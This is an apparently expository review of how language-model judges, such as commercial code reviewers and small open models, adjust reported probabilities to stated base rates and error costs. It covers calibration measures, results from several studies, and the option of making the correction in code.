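If the prompt gives a failure rate of 10% but half of the test patches fail, the Brier score penalises a judge for using the stated rate correctly. For the patches in the first table of counts, a judge that makes the exact correction reports .31 for flagged patches and .027 for unflagged ones. A judge that ignores the stated rate reports .80 and .20. Their Brier scores (average squared error, where lower is better) are .296 and .160 respectively.

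Reweighting the test set solves this. Each case gets a weight equal to the stated share of its class divided by that class's share of the test set:

- Failing patches: .10/.50 = 0.2.
- Passing patches: .90/.50 = 1.8.

With these weights, the score of the judge that makes the correction improves to .075, and its average report falls from .167 to .10, which matches the stated rate. The other judge's score stays at .160.

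These weights are right only if the change is a prior-probability shift. Kudum and colleagues used a balanced test set and treated their 10% condition as a test of direction, not of calibration. Weighting also makes the results less precise. At a 10% base rate, a test set of 500 failing and 500 passing patches gives about the same precision as 610 equally weighted cases.

### Stated and experienced base rates

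A judge can also learn a base rate from examples. The prompt might list the results of 20 recent patches, two of which failed, instead of stating that 10% of patches fail. This test has a different correct answer, because 20 results leave the underlying rate uncertain.

If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the next patch fails after k failures in n cases is (k + 1)/(n + 2). *Same Answer, Different Future* uses this formula for an observer of coin tosses. Two failures in 20 give 3/22, or .136. A judge that uses .136 instead of .10 as its prior correctly allows for the small sample, but a team that treated .10 as a stated rate would calculate a slope of 0.84 and conclude that the judge underuses the base rate.

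Examples that include the patches as well as their results show the judge what failing patches look like, so they can change both its prior and how it interprets the evidence. In Laubrock's experiments, 16 labelled examples improved most models' ability to tell human-written from AI-generated texts. To test only the use of an experienced base rate, the team should list the results without the patches.

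A judge can't learn the base rate just by reviewing many patches if each call starts a new conversation. Even within one conversation, it has only its own guesses unless someone gives it the results.

### Written probabilities and token probabilities

There are two common ways to get a probability from a language-model judge. The team can ask it to write a number, or it can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Language models produce text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some models' interfaces give the probability of each possible token. If the prompt ends with a question whose answer is "fail" or "pass", then

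token log-odds = ln P("fail") − ln P("pass").

Written probabilities work with any model and let the judge reason first, but they are often rounded and can vary between calls. Token probabilities can show changes too small to affect a rounded number, and they rarely reach 0 or 1.

Measuring a model's answer by its token probabilities requires extra precautions. Laubrock added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, asked every question with the two options in both orders, and averaged the results. Laubrock excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if the two answers had a combined probability below .30, because the ratio between two improbable words is weak evidence of the model's answer. Models that normally reason before answering had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply when they can reason first.

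Token log-odds may also be on the wrong scale. A model that strongly prefers one word in every answer will have large log-odds and probably a large slope, even if it gives the base rate no more weight than the evidence. Laubrock therefore also compared the shift caused by a new base rate with the spread of log-odds across texts. For a patch judge, it is more direct to estimate *a* from warning cards of known reliability.

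It is also unclear how well token probabilities represent what guides a model's decisions. Imran and colleagues, who used the probabilities of whole phrases, list this as a limitation of their study. Written probabilities raise the same question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same medical case in another. Knowing the decision helped predict the patient's true condition even when the reported probability was already known, though only slightly for the strongest models. The reported probability therefore left out some of the relevant information behind the decision.

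A team with test results could apply this check to both kinds of probability and see which one the judge's decisions add less to. For the main experiment, the team should measure the kind it will use in practice. If a manager or another program will read the judge's written probability, a slope of 1 in the token probabilities does not guarantee that the written number changes correctly with the base rate.

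## What language-model judges do when told a different base rate

Two studies from 2026 changed the base rate in a prompt and measured how far language models' reported probabilities moved. Kudum and colleagues tested commercial code reviewers in July, and Laubrock tested small open-weight models in November. Every model's average reported probability moved in the right direction. The small models' shifts ranged from 6% to almost 400% of the exact correction. The published figures aren't enough to determine the size of the commercial reviewers' shifts.

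### Four commercial code reviewers

The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex). Each saw the issue, the whole patch and the surrounding code, and had no tools or memory of earlier calls. The base-rate experiment was a small part of the study, with 160 matched pairs of prompts per reviewer. Half the pairs showed a WARNING card and half a CLEAR card, both with a stated reliability of .80. Within each pair, one prompt gave an "assumed deployment base rate" of .50 and the other gave .10. In both prompts, the error costs were equal and the decision threshold was .50.

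The table shows how far each reviewer's average report fell. The last three columns give the log-odds slope that each fall would imply under three assumptions about the reports at the .50 rate. These slopes are not from the study and assume that every patch has the same slope.

| Reviewer | Average fall (95% interval) | Slope if all reports started at .50 | Slope if half started at .80 and half at .20 | Slope if half started at .95 and half at .05 |
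|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .204 (.168 to .237) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Grok | .239 (.195 to .279) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Mistral | .094 (.076 to .112) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | .179 (.149 to .207) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

The falls are in the right direction, but judging their size requires the starting report for each patch. Grok's reports could have averaged .50 because they all started at .50, in which case its fall was less than half the correct size, or because half started at .95 and half at .05, in which case its fall was too large. The paper plots average reports but has no table of starting values for individual patches. Kudum and colleagues have released all 15,792 responses, so anyone could fit the slopes patch by patch.

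Another part of the study suggests that the last column is the least realistic. In 400 prompts per reviewer that also stated a rate of .50 and equal costs, the reviewers made the wrong decision on 35% to 48% of patches. At those error rates, always reporting .95 or .05 would have given Brier scores of .32 to .44. The actual scores were .23 to .26, close to the .25 that a reviewer would get by always reporting .50. So most reports were probably moderate, which would mean that all four reviewers underused the new rate and Mistral used it least. This inference is rough because the cards in those prompts came from the real warning model and were weaker evidence than a card with a reliability of .80.

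It is also unclear why a reviewer might have moved too little. As a control, the study included 60 arithmetic problems per reviewer, each with an invented prior, likelihood and cost. The results could have shown whether the reviewers were able to do the calculation, but the paper does not report them.

### When only the costs change

Kudum and colleagues also changed the penalties for errors while keeping the base rate at .50. Each reviewer saw 400 matched pairs of prompts. In one prompt, both errors carried the same penalty. In the other, the penalty for accepting a failing patch was ten times that for rejecting a passing one, and the printed decision threshold fell from .50 to .091. The reported probability of failure should have stayed the same, but it changed by .136 to .169 on average. DeepSeek gave the same probability in both prompts for only 31% of pairs, and the other reviewers did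 so for about 10%.

Some of this was random variation. The third column subtracts the average difference between identical calls, which the study measured on 40 prompts per reviewer. The last two columns give the average signed change across the 160 prompts of the base-rate experiment, so random differences mostly cancel out.

| Reviewer | Average size of change under new costs | Change beyond random variation (95% interval) | Average signed change under new costs | Average signed change under the lower base rate |
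|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .148 | .020 (−.027 to .066) | −.068 | −.204 |
| Grok | .136 | .038 (.013 to .066) | +.001 | −.239 |
| Mistral | .169 | .068 (.047 to .095) | −.079 | −.094 |
| GPT-5.5 | .153 | .049 (.029 to .069) | −.096 | −.179 |

The change exceeded random variation for three reviewers, while the result for DeepSeek was inconclusive.

The last two columns are also relevant to the base-rate result. Mistral lowered its reports almost as much when mistakes became more costly as when failures became rarer. Both prompts contained a new number close to .1 (the threshold of .091 or the base rate of .10), so Mistral may have moved its reports towards that number in each case. With a CLEAR card, it reported the exact threshold in 37 of 80 cases. Grok's average report, by contrast, hardly changed with the costs but fell by .239 with the base rate, which is hard to explain as a tendency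 to move towards any small number. For GPT-5.5, changing the costs had over half as much effect as changing the base rate.

Three of the four reviewers reported less risk when accepting a failing patch became more harmful, and these lower reports led to bad decisions. If rejecting a passing patch counts as a loss of 1, rejecting everything gives a loss of 1 per issue in this dataset. The reviewers' own decisions gave losses between 1.365 and 3.740. GPT-5.5 did worst, although it gave the most accurate probabilities when the prompt mentioned no losses. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the .091 threshold to the probabilities from prompts that weighted both errors equally, the loss was between 1.000 and 1.130. If a prompt introduces a new base rate and new losses together, it is therefore hard to tell which of them moved the probability.

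### Six families of small open models

Laubrock asked models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were by a human or an AI. For each of six model families, the study compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, also trained to follow instructions and answer questions. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

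The measure was the log-odds of the answer "AI", computed from the model's token probabilities. The exact correction adds ln 16, or 2.77, to every text's log-odds when the stated share rises from 20% to 80%. The slope is the observed shift divided by 2.77.

| Model | Shift, base model | Slope | Shift, post-trained model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 0.06 | 10.65 | 3.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 10.93 | 3.94 |
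| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 0.15 | 6.25 | 2.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5.39 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 0.51 | 3.67 | 1.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 | 0.42 | 1.21 | 0.44 |

All six base models underused the stated share, and five of the six post-trained models overused it. If the evidence about a text is evenly balanced, the probability that an AI wrote it should rise from .20 to .80 when the stated share does. A judge that shifted as much as the small Gemma base model would raise that probability only from about .48 to .52. One that shifted as much as the larger post-trained Gemma would raise it from about .004 to .996, so the stated share would practically decide the answer.

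The post-trained models also shifted unevenly across texts. The standard deviation of their shift between texts reached 3.14, which is larger than the full exact correction, compared with at most 0.33 for the base models.

Yes/no answers can hide these shifts. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the criterion for answering "AI" appeared not to move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares. Post-trained Qwen3's log-odds, for example, shifted by 3.67, but its criterion moved by only 0.07 on average. Someone who counted its verdicts would have concluded that the base rate had no effect.

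Class order had the largest effect in the small post-trained Gemma, whose shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when Laubrock named the human share first instead of the AI share. Two other families were tested this way. The shift fell from 5.39 to 4.37 in post-trained OLMo 2 and rose slightly, from 1.21 to 1.48, in OLMo 3 Think. The three base models still shifted too little.

Some of the apparent overuse may be general exaggeration, because post-training made the models respond more strongly to everything, including the texts. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds of the post-trained models had a standard deviation of 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the base models. Measured in these standard deviations, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. This relative weight increased in five families and fell in OLMo 3 Think. But when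 the human share was named first, it increased in the small Gemma and not in OLMo 2. In Grether's model, post-training clearly raised the weight on the prior, but it is less certain how much it raised that weight relative to the weight on the evidence.

Laubrock uses the exact correction of 2.77 as a reference point and warns against treating it as a norm for every situation. For instance, a sensible judge may give a stated rate less weight if the rate could change. The reference also assumes that the log-odds of two answer words express the model's probability, which is doubtful for base models that put only about half their probability on those words. These cautions could justify some of the small shifts, but they do less to justify a shift of 10.93, because distrust of the stated rate is a reason to shift by less than 2.77.

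The commercial reviewers probably underused the base rate they were given, while most of the small post-trained models overused it. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain why the results diverged. The reviewers gave a written probability, and GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering. The small models had to answer immediately, and Laubrock measured their token probabilities. The studies also used different tasks and worded the base rate differently. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, and the slopes vary too much for either result to reliably predict how those models behave.

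### Base rates in words and in examples

A prompt can also convey a base rate without stating a number. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists and asked for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives. With no context, the correct diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases. The share rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that this was a quiz, which favours rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones, and fell to 59.9% when the prompt described a patient at a primary care clinic.

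The fall is as much a sign of good reasoning as the rise. Common diseases are more likely in primary care, so a model that treated the prompt as accurate should have listed more of them and missed more of the quiz's rare ones. In one case, the model diagnosed an ordinary pelvic infection until the prompt mentioned the quiz, and then correctly named a rare bacterial disease. But the effects were modest, and Fukushima and colleagues ran each prompt only once. The rise came mostly from the two alternative diagnoses. The first diagnosis was correct in 57.8% of cases without context and 60.2% with the quiz explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompts stated no base rates and the model reported no probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the model adjusted by the right amount.

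Coin flips are a simpler test because there is no evidence about the individual case, so the right answer is the stated rate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told small open models that a coin lands on heads a certain percentage of the time and measured the probability they gave to heads. Base models gave heads a probability of about .60 to .80 whatever rate the prompt stated. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. In one family of base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made no clear difference.

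Listing flips worked better than stating the rate. Three flips improved the models' estimates noticeably, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate. Gupta and colleagues then generated sequences in which the coin switched from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips. The models' estimates resembled those of a Bayesian observer who discounts older results by multiplying all earlier counts by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new flip.

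Such discounting would matter to a team that lists recent test results in its prompt. Suppose that a judge with no prior of its own multiplies the earlier counts by .9 with each new result, and that two of the last 20 patches failed. It would estimate a failure rate of .22 if the failures were the two latest results and .03 if they were the two oldest. Some discounting is sensible if the failure rate is changing, but if it is stable, the team would do better to shuffle the list.

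Two studies of judges suggest other ways a stated base rate could fail to have the right effect, although neither study tested a stated rate. Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges new definitions of "unsafe". The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, when they should have changed over 15%. They did use some of the information in the prompt, since explanations of recent slang raised their average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by .06. They also adapted over twice as often when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions. Most could even follow an absurd rule that only ball sports are unsafe. These results suggest that the judges understood the new definitions but had strong associations with the word "unsafe". A code reviewer might have similar associations with "failing", and a team could check by running the slope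 test with neutral labels.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that assessed whether documents were current, using the documents' texts and a separate record. The record led them to miss some problems. When the prompt gave the record less authority or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these problems again, and Claude caught seven of the eight it had missed. But their false alarms also rose back to about the level seen with the texts alone. The judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other for each item. If a reviewer treated a stated failure rate the same way, it would follow the rate for some patches and ignore it for others. The average slope could then look reasonable even though hardly any individual report was right.

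### Knowing the rule and using it

Language models could solve textbook base-rate problems several years ago. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had answered in a survey. They ran each case 100 times and compared the median estimates with reference values from research.

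| Case | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive result: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
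| Hypothetical test | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

The last row is a pure statistics problem, which GPT-4 solved and the typical clinician did not. In the heart case, GPT-4 also started from a roughly correct prior of 3%, but it raised the probability to 69% after a positive result. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, whereas the reference values imply 2 or 3, so GPT-4 greatly overrated the test. In the urine case, its prior was wrong too, probably because the question described the patient as having an infection. GPT-4 is too old for these numbers to describe current models, but they show that a model can solve arithmetic problems and still give poor probabilities for real cases.

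The order of the questions can also matter. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* describes an experiment about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models were told that one of them had performed surgery and estimated the probability that this person was the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always estimated that nurses never perform surgery, which implies a probability of 1. It reported 1 in all 210 sessions when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median report was .95 when it made those estimates afterward. Asking a judge to state the strength of the evidence first may therefore make its probability more consistent with its own assumptions, even if those assumptions are wrong.

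The prompt can also state the updating rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play the court in trials from London's Old Bailey. They told the models to follow Bayes' theorem or one of several distorted versions, including Grether's model with set weights on the prior and the evidence. Large models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could follow the rules approximately, but small ones struggled. Extra training on the rules reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% at settings the training had not covered. The weight a large model gives the prior therefore depends partly on its instructions. A code reviewer might use a new failure rate better if its prompt also explained the correction, and the slope test would show whether it did.

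### Updating in the prompt or in code

Ordinary software can do the calculation instead. Kudum and colleagues compared the two approaches using warning cards with a stated reliability of .55, .80 or .95. In one approach, the reviewer saw the card and revised its own probability. In the other, the reviewer gave a probability without seeing the card, and code added the logarithm of the card's likelihood ratio to the log-odds of that probability. The expected Brier score was lower (better) with the code, by the amounts shown in the table.

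| Reviewer | Reliability .55 | Reliability .80 | Reliability .95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .013 | .055 | .212 |
| Grok | .006 | .054 | .093 |
| Mistral | .003 | .002 | .003 |
| GPT-5.5 | −.003 | .046 | .009 |

The code did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by .041 on average. The exception was GPT-5.5 with a card that was barely better than chance. The advantage ranged from almost nothing for Mistral to .212 for DeepSeek with the most reliable card. No simple adjustment to the prompted reports would have removed the difference for every reviewer, since DeepSeek and Mistral responded to the same cards in opposite directions.

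This experiment tested new evidence about a patch, not a new base rate, but the calculation is the same. A CLEAR card with a reliability of .90 has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so it should lower the log-odds by 2.20, the same amount as a fall in the base rate from .50 to .10. Reviewers may still treat the two differently, so a direct comparison for base rates would be more convincing. The scoring also assumed that the reliability given in the prompt for each card was correct. Code gives full weight to whatever number is entered, so a team has to discount a doubtful failure rate first.

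For a team with some labelled patches, the evidence favours adjusting for the failure rate in code. The reviewer's prompt should ask only for the probability of failure and omit the failure rate, the error costs and the threshold. Kudum and colleagues used this kind of prompt and calibrated the reports on 320 patches, half of which had failed. To adapt such reports to a failure rate of 10%, a team would subtract 2.20 from the calibrated log-odds and then apply its own threshold. If the prompt also gave the failure rate, a reviewer with a slope of 0.5 would already have made half of this adjustment, and the full correction in code would lower the probability too far. A patch rated .80 before any adjustment would end up at .13 instead of the correct .31.

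The correction can't make up for weak evidence. After calibration, DeepSeek's Brier score was .2496, barely below the .25 that comes from always reporting .50. If its calibrated reports were accurate, they were typically about .48 or .52, which become .09 and .11 at a base rate of .10. GPT-5.5's score was .2216, which corresponds to typical reports of about .33 and .67, and the same base rate changes these to .05 and .18. When the evidence is this weak, the base rate largely determines the answer, and misusing it can do more harm than misreading the patch.

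Describing the change in the prompt is still the practical choice when nobody can reduce it to a few numbers. The radiology quiz had hundreds of possible diagnoses, and a hospital probably doesn't know each one's old and new base rates. Telling the model what kind of patients to expect at least moved its diagnoses in the right direction. A team without labelled cases is in a similar position, because it can't estimate the judge's unstated prior and so doesn't know how much to subtract. It can still measure how the judge's reports respond to a stated rate before deciding whether to include one in the prompt.
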